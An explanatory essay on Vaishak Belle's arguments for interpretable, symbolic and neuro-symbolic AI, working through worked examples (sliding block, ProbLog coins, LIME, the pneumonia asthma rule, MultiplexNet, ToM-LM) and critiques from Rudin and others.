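# Vaishak Belle on interpretability and the case for symbolic, explainable AI

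## Belle's work and what counts as an interpretable model

Vaishak Belle is a computer scientist who works on combining formal logic with probability and machine learning. His University of Edinburgh profile page, *Dr Vaishak Belle*, lists him as a Reader, the rank just below professor, and as Director of Research and Innovation at the Bayes Centre, the university's centre for data science and AI. Belle made the case for symbolic, explainable AI in a conference paper, *Logic meets Probability* (2017), and presented it to a wider scientific readership in *The quest for interpretable and responsible artificial intelligence* (2019). He and Ioannis Papantonis then surveyed techniques for explaining machine learning models in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), which is aimed at people in industry. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, an undated position paper written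 when o1 was OpenAI's newest reasoning model, Belle defends logic against its critics. The latest of the main texts is *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

### Written rules and learned models

In many AI systems of the 1980s, such as those for logistics or automated diagnosis, an expert wrote down knowledge of the problem as formulas or rules, and a search procedure looked for a solution. Knowledge in this form is a symbolic representation, in which each formula, rule or line of a program has a defined meaning. In a 2017 paper, Belle traces the idea to a 1958 paper in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed writing what a system needs to know in a formal language and leaving a general-purpose algorithm to work out what to do. For Belle, the main advantage is that outsiders can read the representation and improve the system's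 behaviour by adding statements to it.

In machine learning, a programmer instead chooses a general kind of model with adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes the numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition, most of the numbers are weights on the connections between layers of simple units. Nobody decides in advance what any one weight stands for. In his 2019 article, Belle acknowledges that this method has an advantage, because people tend to describe a domain too rigidly and a model learned from data can capture patterns and randomness that an expert would have missed.

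The problem, according to the same article, is that many of these techniques are black boxes. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but the "decision logic is not understandable to us". Belle's examples include a well-known experiment in which a neural network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, the network labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Networks of this kind score very well on ordinary test images, but those scores don't show which changes to an image would change its label. Belle and Marcus still described neural networks as black boxes in 2026.

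### What Belle means by interpretability

"Interpretability is hard to define precisely", Belle wrote in 2019, and offered the analogy of a moving object. We probably understand what set it moving and what could stop it. We can also ask how far it would have gone if it had been heavier, the force greater, or the floor smoother. Because a concise description covers the whole system, we can study the laws behind the movement.

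School physics shows how much the analogy demands. Suppose someone gives a block of mass m a shove of impulse J (force multiplied by time), and the block slides to rest on a level floor with friction coefficient μ. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, it travels a distance

```
d = J² / (2 μ g m²)
```

Doubling the mass cuts the distance to a quarter, doubling the shove quadruples it, and halving the friction doubles it. Anyone who has the formula can answer all three of Belle's questions, even for blocks that nobody has pushed.

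Few learned models come with a line like that. Belle concedes that expecting this of learning methods is "challenging, perhaps impossible", so the moving object is best taken as an ideal. Later in the article, Belle uses a weaker working definition, under which a model is interpretable if an expert could in principle understand the nature of the computation and its output.

The phrase "in principle" matters here because an expert can in principle follow every multiplication inside a neural network. Some people even argue that all models are interpretable because anyone can read the code. Belle rejects this argument because the architecture and training procedure may be fully open and still reveal very little about the decision logic that emerged from training. If so, access to the steps is not enough, and the steps must also mean something to the person who follows them. Belle comes close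 to this point in cautioning that a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) will be hard to understand if its features are too fine-grained or too vague, however simple its form, and that someone may have to translate those features into the user's own terms.

The survey by Belle and Papantonis breaks the notion up further, under the name of transparency:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through it to its output unaided.
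- It is decomposable if a person can split it into inputs, parameters and computations and explain each part.
- It has algorithmic transparency if a person can understand, at least through mathematical analysis, the procedure that produces the output.

A model can have one of these without the others. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past case most similar to a new one and copies its label. The procedure is clear, but with hundreds of variables nobody could carry it out in their head. The same is true of a model with a very large number of simple rules. A neural network with no hidden layers, by contrast, might be small enough to simulate. Belle and Papantonis conclude that the distinction between transparent and opaque models "is not binary", although practitioners conventionally class decision trees and linear regression as transparent and deep networks as opaque. By this account,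 a model's size matters as well as its type. The 2019 definition, with its "in principle", leaves size out.

### Interpretable models and explanations

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. A bank's tree might first test whether an applicant's income exceeds some threshold, then check for missed payments, and end every path in "approve" or "refuse". Decision trees are the standard example of an interpretable model, but Belle points out that an extremely large one may seem impenetrable to a lay person. A tree of yes-or-no tests twenty levels deep can have 2²⁰ end points, just over a million. An expert can still trace any single refusal through at most twenty tests, but the applicant would learn very little from a printout of them.

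Belle therefore separates having an interpretable model from obtaining an explanation, which is an account of a particular decision suited to the person who asks for it. Drawing on social scientists and philosophers, the 2019 article lists what such an account needs:

- It should be contrastive, and so make clear why this happened and not that. The refused applicant wants to know why the bank did not approve: two missed payments, say, where one would have been acceptable.
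- It should be minimal, and so leave out the tests that made no difference.
- It should be social, and so take account of what the asker already knows. A loan officer may need only the threshold, while the applicant may first need to hear what the bank counts as a missed payment.

To get any of this from the tree, someone has to search it for the nearest path that ends in "approve", compare that path with the one the application took, and put the difference into words. Anyone can then check the result against the tree. Belle notes that people can always produce a textual or visual rationalisation for a black box, but that whether it is faithful to the model is a separate problem. In 2019, Belle expected that the methods "likely to be successful" at this level would combine causal inference with a model of the user, but the article reports no experiment to support this forecast.

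### Two coins

Belle's position paper on logic contains a program small enough to check by hand. It is in ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to logical statements:

```
0.5::heads1.
0.6::heads2.
twoHeads :- heads1, heads2.
```

The first line gives coin 1 a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and the second gives coin 2 a probability of 0.6. (Belle's accompanying sentence mistakenly calls the 0.6 coin unbiased; the fair coin is coin 1.) The last line is a rule in which ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so twoHeads is true if both coins land heads. The two tosses give four possible worlds. ProbLog treats the tosses as independent, so each world's weight is the product of the probabilities of its two outcomes.

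| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| heads | tails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| tails | heads | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| tails | tails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

The weights add up to 1. To find the probability of any statement about the coins, pick out the worlds where the statement is true and add their weights. This is weighted model counting, which Belle writes as

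```
WMC(φ, w) = Σ_{M ⊨ φ} Π_{l ∈ M} w(l)
```

Here φ is the statement and M ranges over the worlds that make it true. Each l is a literal, meaning a basic fact or its negation, and w gives its weight, such as 0.6 for "coin 2 is heads" and 0.4 for "coin 2 is not heads". The product gives the weight of one world, and the sum adds these weights together. Only one world has two heads, so the probability of twoHeads is 0.30. Belle notes that probabilistic inference in Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables and their dependencies, also reduces to this calculation.

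Now suppose a friend looks at the coins and reports at least one head, and we want the probability that coin 1 is heads. The report rules out the world with two tails, leaving worlds with a total weight of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80. The worlds where coin 1 is heads weigh 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the probability is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, up from 0.5 before the report. Here we reason backwards from an observation to the facts behind it, and the programmer did not have to plan for the question.

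If someone swapped coin 2 for one that lands heads with probability 0.9, only one number in the program would change, from 0.6 to 0.9, because that number represents the bias of coin 2 and nothing else. The probability of two heads would then be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The table of weights is not enough to answer a counterfactual query about a particular toss. Suppose coin 1 landed heads and coin 2 landed tails, and we ask whether there would have been two heads had coin 2 landed heads. If the program describes how the tosses come about, the answer is yes, because coin 1 does not depend on coin 2 and would still have landed heads. But a rigged device could produce the same four weights. In this device, coin 2 falls first, and a hidden switch, set at random with even odds, makes coin 1 either match coin 2 or land opposite. A head and a tail now mean that the switch was on "opposite", so coin 1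 would have landed tails had coin 2 landed heads. This is why Belle says that counterfactual queries require the mechanism that determines the variables as well as the probabilities. He adds that the mechanism can be hard to identify without experts.

The remark applies to more than neural networks. Most machine learning models rest on statistical associations, and Belle writes that one could accuse all of them of having no decision logic as such. That would include a small, readable decision tree learned from data. A bank can rerun any model, black box or not, on an application with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. But it cannot tell from the model alone whether a higher income would also have changed the applicant's debts. By the standard of the moving object, then, being able to read a model is only part of what Belle wants.

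Unlike a neural network, the coin program has named parts that a person can inspect, alter and recombine. Suppose someone trained a network on thousands of recorded pairs of tosses to output the probability of two heads. It might well arrive at 0.30, but no weight in it would be the bias of coin 2. There would be no number to change to 0.9, so the owner would have to record tosses of the new coin and train again. The owner also couldn't use the network to answer the friend's question, because it was built for a single output. In his 2017 paper, Belle attributes the program's advantages to formal languages in general: people can scrutinise them, add new knowledge to them, and use them to describe decisions in higher-level concepts. In the coin program, adding a prize for two heads would take one more line, and twoHeads is a small example of a higher-level concept.

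The coin example makes the method look easier than it is. Each extra coin doubles the number of worlds, and thirty coins give more than a billion. Solvers can avoid listing them all. Belle describes one way, which is to compile the formula once into a circuit. Each query then takes time polynomial in the circuit's size, but the circuit can be enormous. As with the giant decision tree, a reader could understand every line of the thirty-coin program and still be unable to follow the calculation by hand.

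Pictures are harder still, because even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, an example Belle and Marcus use, allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns. They think a purely expert-driven approach to such data is unlikely to succeed unless neural networks do the data-heavy computation. They favour neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic representations or reasoning.

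## The argument against relying on explanations made afterwards

Many organisations already use black boxes, and rebuilding them is expensive. It would be cheaper to keep the model and attach a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training by approximating or probing a model that stays opaque. Belle's 2019 article contains an argument against relying on this, although Belle never sets it out formally:

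1. Patterns that machines learn from data fail in ways nobody can fully anticipate, so people have to scrutinise them.
2. Those who let a model decide about people must sometimes justify the decision, for instance by proving that they did not discriminate.
3. To justify a decision, they need the logic that actually produced it.
4. A post hoc approximation may not be faithful to that logic.

The third step is only implied. Belle writes that a party in court needs an explanation of why it took the disputed action, but does not say that the explanation must give the model's real logic. Belle states the fourth step cautiously, writing that "it is not always clear" that the approximations match how the model works.

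### A panda and an asthma rule

Belle illustrates unforeseen failure with two cases. The panda that a network relabelled as a gibbon comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which traces the failure to arithmetic that applies to much simpler models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total changes by

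```
ε × m × n
```

With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and the ε of 0.007 used on the panda, the total changes by 3.5. Logistic regression converts the total into a probability, and a change of 3.5 is enough to raise that probability from 15% to 85%.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Stronger noise, which still left the digits legible to people, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Practitioners class logistic regression as transparent, so transparency was no protection here. Training on altered images cut one neural network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The panda example is a reason to scrutinise models, but it does not show that an interpretable model would have done better.

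Belle's other case is a model that rated asthmatics as less likely than other patients to die of pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in full in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) A less accurate system learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

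Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have withheld the care that had kept them alive. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

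Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and 46 features for each. Their model has the form

```
log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)
```

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can look at all 46 curves and 10 heat maps, and can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the authors suspect that early, aggressive care explains these associations too. In a talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that the rules from the 1990s contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease.

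This case supports Belle much better than the panda does, with two qualifications. The readable rules exposed an error in the data, but they were only indirect evidence about the networks and missed other patterns that the networks may well have learned. Someone also had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to recognize the error. Slides by Caruana (2022) describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment, and a reader couldn't tell from the curves alone which use is safe.

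### How a local surrogate works

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain how a black box classified a document, LIME goes through these steps:

1. List the words in the document.
2. Make many variants, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
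3. Run the black box on every variant and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than K words, and present its weights as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate

```
ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of  L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²
```

Here f is the black box, and g is a candidate from the family G of simple models. z is a variant of the case x, and z′ lists which words are present in it and which are absent. The closeness weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z moves away from x. L therefore measures how badly g approximates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity.

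Explanations made afterwards can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME, a post hoc method, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. This was much the same kind of mistake as the asthma rule.

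A small example shows how LIME can mislead. Let the black box be f = x₁ × x₂ and the case to explain be (1, 0). LIME as published switches features on and off, but the problem is easier to see if we change them by small amounts a and b instead. The output is then (1 + a) × b = b + ab. Since ab is tiny, the best linear surrogate is g = x₂, which gives x₁ no weight. If a and b are independent and typically about 0.1 in size, this surrogate accounts for 99% of the variation in the output, so it would easily pass a check of local faithfulness. Yet once x₂ equals 1, the output is x₁. Suppose x₁ stands for income and x₂ for job security. An applicant who was told that only job security mattered, and who then found a secure job, would discover that the output now depended on income.

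Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter globally but not locally. They also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though users can estimate how well an explanation fits. Belle and Papantonis add that "local" is hard to define when there are many variables, and that a slight change to the case can produce a very different explanation.

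### Whether such explanations have to be wrong

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes relying on explanations made afterwards more strongly than Belle does. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong.

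A surrogate model could match every output of the original model and still reach those outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a score calculated without it. Rudin considers ProPublica's model a summary of a trend in the scores rather than an explanation of them.

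The COMPAS point seems right, but the general argument does not show that every explanation "must be wrong". It shows that a simpler replacement for a model will differ from it somewhere, and an explanation of one decision does not have to replace the model. Rudin's appendix describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets any one of hundreds of conditions. The lender can give an applicant a short, complete and faithful reason by showing the single condition that applied. Some statements about a black box can also be exact. For example, a bank can delete one missed payment from an application, rerun the model and report the new output.

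Interpretable models often need some computation afterwards too, as the bank's decision tree did. According to *No silver bullet*, a study of explanations for such models, people who read reasons off them by hand can end up with many redundant ones. Even if the tree refuses anyone with two missed payments whatever their income, a refused applicant's path through it still includes the income test. An algorithm can remove such tests efficiently, and the result is correct because the algorithm works on the tree itself. So whether an explanation comes before or after training matters less than whether it comes from the model or from a stand-in.

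### Belle's own use of post hoc methods

Belle does not reject post hoc methods. The 2019 article includes them among four strategies that people can combine. Experts can write an interpretable model themselves, such as a three-line probabilistic program for how an infection spreads, and learn only its probabilities from data. They can train an interpretable classifier. If the model is too large to read, they can let users question it, as when a pathologist might ask how infection rates differ between two social networks. Or they can summarise a black box after the fact, as LIME does. The worry about faithfulness is a caveat to this last strategy.

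The 2020 survey goes further and covers how to use post hoc methods. Where explainability is essential, Belle and Papantonis recommend trying transparent models first, then using an opaque model with several post hoc methods if these perform badly. They illustrate this with Jane, a fictional data scientist at a bank, who finds transparent models too inaccurate for loan approvals and chooses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

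Jane begins with SHAP, which gives each feature a score for its average contribution to one decision. Her colleagues want to know what salary would turn a refusal into an approval, which SHAP cannot show, so she varies the salary, holds everything else fixed and plots the output. When the bank's experts dispute a refusal, she searches for the smallest change that would reverse it and finds that one missed payment was responsible. Finally, she extracts rules from the forest. One rule, which approves applicants who earn over £20,000 and have missed no payments, covers 80% of customers and makes no errors on them.

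The salary plot and the missed payment are exact results from rerunning the model. SHAP is less reliable because in practice it uses approximations, such as treating the features as independent, which salary and missed payments probably are not. The survey also cites research in which attackers manipulated popular explanation methods. Using several methods lets people answer more questions, but the methods' agreement is weak evidence if they share a false assumption.

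In *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, including Belle, describe a course built on the survey. They accept that there are good arguments for starting with transparent models, but teach explanations made afterwards because they expect most businesses to go on using conventional models.

### Three objections

In the 2019 article, Belle answers three arguments against insisting on interpretability. One is that black boxes are more accurate. DARPA, the US military research agency, had published a chart on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Belle replies that critics found the chart ill-defined and that interpretable methods "seem to be closing the gap". Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data.

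For tables of meaningful features, the evidence favours Belle. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports similar error rates for a model that predicts an arrest within two years if a person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

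| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and heat maps | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models perform better on one task and practically tie on the other. But the readmission model has 4,456 terms, and the paper examines only the six most important ones for each of three patients.

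The argument is weaker for images and text, and nobody has built a readable model that writes software or converses as large neural networks do. Belle and Papantonis wrote in 2020 that transparent models often perform somewhat worse. They kept DARPA's picture of a trade-off "for the sake of simplicity" and mentioned its critics in a footnote.

The objection has moral force where the gap in accuracy is real. *Stop comparing spells*, an article on reasoning in medicine, describes a hypothetical choice between a readable model that catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that catches 85%. The opaque model would give 100 more warnings per 1,000 such patients. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports that some ethicists think doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average. But a higher score does not always mean that more patients would live, which may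 partly answer the objection. In the pneumonia case, a test on past records would have rewarded the networks for the asthma pattern. A trial that measured outcomes could settle the matter, and if the opaque model still did better, Belle's article offers little reason to refuse it.

The second objection is that people also make up reasons after the fact. Belle replies that this may be acceptable in personal life, but is not something to aspire to when we want to understand the principles of physics or biology. That changes the subject, because the objection is hardest to answer in the case of loan officers and judges, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones either. A better reply is that we can cross-examine an official and hold them to the same reasons in the next case, whereas a bank may apply one faulty model to every applicant.

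The third objection, that anyone can read the code, fails for neural networks but is stronger for models that are merely secret. Rudin distinguishes these from models too complicated to understand, and thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Even then, according to *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023), a transparent model can mislead an audience it does not suit.

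### What a refused applicant is owed

The premise most open to doubt is that justifying a decision requires the model's actual logic. It is plausible as a general view of accountability. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how public bodies answer for algorithms, distinguishes accountability from merely releasing information by the ability to probe the reasons for a decision. But some complaints can be investigated without the model's logic. For example, an auditor can compare a bank's decisions to find out whether it approves fewer women than men with similar records.

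Someone who suspects a mistake in their file needs to know which entries affected the result. Rudin notes that typing errors are common in COMPAS surveys. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys contain at least one error. With three entries the figure is 3%, and the person can check all three.

Belle's article mentions a proposal to meet European data protection law with counterfactual answers, which tell a refused loan applicant what change would have reversed the decision. Rudin doubts that this is enough. Many different changes may have worked, such as cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or finding a job that pays $500 more a week, and the bank does not know which is easiest for the applicant. The answer also doesn't show whether the criterion was fair. It may satisfy an applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan,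 but may not satisfy one who wants to contest the refusal.

When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether European law required an explanation to be faithful. The EU's Court of Justice has since partly settled this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also provides for a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision in high-risk uses, including credit scoring.

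The ruling supports Belle on faithfulness, since a plausible explanation of some other model would not describe what the company actually applied. The ruling does not require an interpretable model, nor does it rule out the kind of counterfactual answer that a bank can get from a black box. Rudin goes further and proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform.

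Interpretability would also leave some complaints unresolved. In *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Ethical AI*, Belle lists it as one of three pressing ethical problems, alongside bias and blame. In 2023, Belle acknowledged that formal definitions of fairness may fail altogether to capture broader ideals such as egalitarianism, and that abstract models may not easily account for cultural and political context. Some harms could therefore go undetected even in a model that is fully open to inspection.

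*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) expresses several definitions of fairness in a formal logic so that researchers can study how they combine. Belle also concedes that specialists in knowledge representation will appreciate its language best and that mainstream machine learning researchers may not find it immediately accessible, so a refused applicant would find it even harder to understand.

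## What symbolic methods add to neural networks, and what they leave opaque

Belle and Marcus credit neural networks with outstanding results in vision and speech, but list six weaknesses that symbolic methods might remedy. Three of them bear on the argument so far:

- Explainability: networks are black boxes.
- Guarantees: a network spreads probability over possible outputs, and some of those outputs may break a rule that has to hold.
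- Structured reasoning: networks recognise patterns well, but have trouble combining steps and cannot reliably tell causes from correlations.

The other three are the need for large amounts of data, the difficulty of adding expert knowledge, and failure in conditions unlike the training data.

Belle's confidence that neural networks need symbolic help varies. Belle and Marcus think the weaknesses of purely neural models are "perhaps fundamentally irreparable". They call neuro-symbolic AI "promising (and perhaps only)" and "likely necessary" for progress, though not sufficient. Belle is more guarded in Future Medicine's *Deep Learning Is Reaching Its Limits. Here's What's Coming* (2025), saying that neuro-symbolic AI may not be the only solution because it still relies on a neural network. The position paper on logic allows that a new architecture or new kinds of training data might let neural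 models reason correctly. It also warns against "silver bulletism", the belief that a single technique will solve all of AI's problems.

A method can fix one weakness without fixing the others. Three methods from Belle's group differ considerably in how much a person can inspect.

### A rule built into the output layer

A logical constraint is a formula that a model's outputs must satisfy. Researchers often teach a network a constraint by penalising violations in the score that training minimises. Training then balances the penalty against the fit to the data, so the trained network may still break the constraint. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021), which Belle co-wrote, instead builds the constraint into the network's last layer.

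Suppose a network chooses the frequency y of a radio transmitter, which must keep off the band between 2 and 5 megahertz because the emergency services use it. So y must be at most 2 or at least 5. The method gives each half of the constraint a formula of its own:

```
branch 1:  y = 2 − g(z)
branch 2:  y = 5 + g(z)

g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)
```

Here z is the number the network would otherwise output, and g turns it into a positive number. If z is 1, then g(z) is about 1.31, and the frequency is either 0.69 or 6.31. During training, the network also learns which branch to take. No value of z gives a frequency of 3, so the guarantee covers untested inputs and would hold even if the network's weights were random.

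The two formulas in the constraint give a full and faithful explanation of why the transmitter did not use 3 megahertz, but they don't explain why it used 0.69 rather than 6.31, because they allow both. The choice of branch and the value of z come from the network, which is as opaque as before.

The guarantee also covers only the requirements someone wrote down. If z is 3, the first branch gives a frequency of −1.05, which is meaningless but satisfies "at most 2". The engineer would have to add a requirement that frequencies be positive.

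Hoernle and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. The photographs are sorted into 100 classes, such as maple and oak, and the classes into 20 groups, such as trees. The constraint made the network assign a high probability, such as 95% or more, to one group.

| Model | Correct class | Correct group | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
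| Penalty during training | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Network designed for the task | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

MultiplexNet confidently assigned every photograph to a group, as its constraint requires. The constraint doesn't ensure that the group is correct, and the network chose the wrong one for 14.6% of the photographs.

Hoernle and colleagues concede that experts cannot always put what they know into a formula. It is unclear how to express "dogs have four legs" in terms of pixels, and many photographs of dogs don't show all four. The number of branches can also grow very large. Twenty transmitters that each had to obey the rule above would need over a million branches, one for each permitted combination. In some emergencies, breaking the rule may also do less harm than keeping it. Hoernle and colleagues reply that experts still need to set boundaries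 so that they can design and test for known worst cases.

### Rules learned from examples

Inductive logic programming is a family of methods that search for rules to fit a set of examples. Given a list of parents and children, and some pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, such a method can find the rule

```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. The rule is the whole model, so nobody has to approximate it, and it also applies to families outside the examples.

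These methods work well with facts that are simply true or false, but have trouble with measurements that are related by curves. Bueff and Belle (2024), in *Learning explanatory logical rules in non-linear domains*, address this with networks whose units imitate logical operations such as "and" and "or", so that ordinary neural training can select the conditions of a rule. The aim is to learn rules that mix categories with measurements. An invented example of such a rule is

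```
brake(Car) :- speed(Car, V), gap(Car, D), V² / (2 μ g) > D.
```

The rule makes a car brake if its stopping distance, calculated with the same physics as the sliding block, is greater than the gap ahead. An engineer could see at once that the rule ignores reaction time, and could lower the friction μ to find out what it would do on ice. This comes close to Belle's ideal of the moving object. Bueff and Belle report that their system can identify non-linear functions from continuous data, but describe the findings as preliminary.

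Of the three methods, this one leaves the most open to inspection if the rules stay short, but they may not. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learned rules with more than 100 literals in experiments that included game playing and drug design. It was far more accurate than existing methods, so insisting on short rules could reduce accuracy. A program can still pick out the conditions that decided a particular case, as with a giant decision tree, but nobody could take in the whole rule at a glance.

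### A translator and a solver

In *ToM-LM*, Tang and Belle (2024) use a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to translate puzzles into a formal language. A separate program, a solver called SMCDEL, then derives the answers by fixed logical rules. The puzzles test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In one, four people each draw a card without revealing it, and some may then show their card to others. The question is whether Cara can now know if Conrad's card is red.

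Tang and Belle trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 150 puzzles with their translations and tested it on 200 others. The combined system answered 91% correctly. The same model answered 58% correctly when it replied directly, and 76% after training on 150 puzzles with their answers. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the gap may be different for them.

The solver receives only the translation, so it can't correct a mistake in it. Suppose Cara has seen only Vasiliki's card, and someone announces that at least one of the four cards is red. Cara still can't tell whether Conrad's is red. In the formal language, card 1 is Vasiliki's, card 2 is Conrad's, and "Agentc:1" means that Cara sees card 1. If the language model writes "Agentc:2" by mistake, the solver will derive that Cara knows the colour of Conrad's card, which follows from the translation but is false in the original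 puzzle.

A grammatical error in the formula stops the solver, so users notice it. If the error is in the formula's meaning, the solver can return a wrong answer with no sign of a problem. This seems to have been rare after training. Of the 200 translations, 189 ran and 182 led to the right answer, so seven ran and gave a wrong one, compared with 58 without the extra training.

A person who knows the notation can compare the translation with the puzzle and find the wrong digit. This is an improvement over a direct answer from the language model, but the comparison does not show why the model wrote a 2 or which other puzzles would lead to the same mistake.

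### Right answers from the wrong concepts

In another common design, a neural network turns raw data into symbols, and the system then applies rules to those symbols to reach conclusions. DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog, works like this. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard such systems as typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules. Even then, an explanation faithful to the rules doesn't show how the network arrived at its symbols.

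The condition about meaning is hard to meet. A driving system might have the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", with its neural network trained only on whether the car should have stopped. If the network learns to label pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop every time it should, so training won't correct the mistake. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance may fail to stop for a pedestrian.

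*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyses such cases, known as reasoning shortcuts, and traces them to four factors: the structure of the rules, the data, the training objective and the design of the network that extracts the concepts. These shortcuts make explanations misleading long before the system is used in an ambulance. If an ordinary car stopped for a pedestrian, the system's record would read "red light". That record would accurately reflect the system's reasoning but misdescribe the street. A reader might trust it more than a post hoc explanation because it came from the system's own rules.

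According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), shortcuts can arise even when the rules are complete and correct and the data contain no errors. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the constraints. Suppose a network learns to read digits only from pairs that add up to 3. If it always reads 1 as 2 and 2 as 1, every total is still right. A single pair of 1s with the total 2 would expose the swap, because the network would read it as 2 + 2 and get 4.

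Designers can therefore remove some shortcuts by choosing their examples well. But *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, final answers alone are not enough to identify the right concepts. A more direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, by marking the pedestrians and red lights in the training images. Marra and colleagues point out that this gives up an advertised advantage of many neuro-symbolic methods, their ability to learn without such labels.

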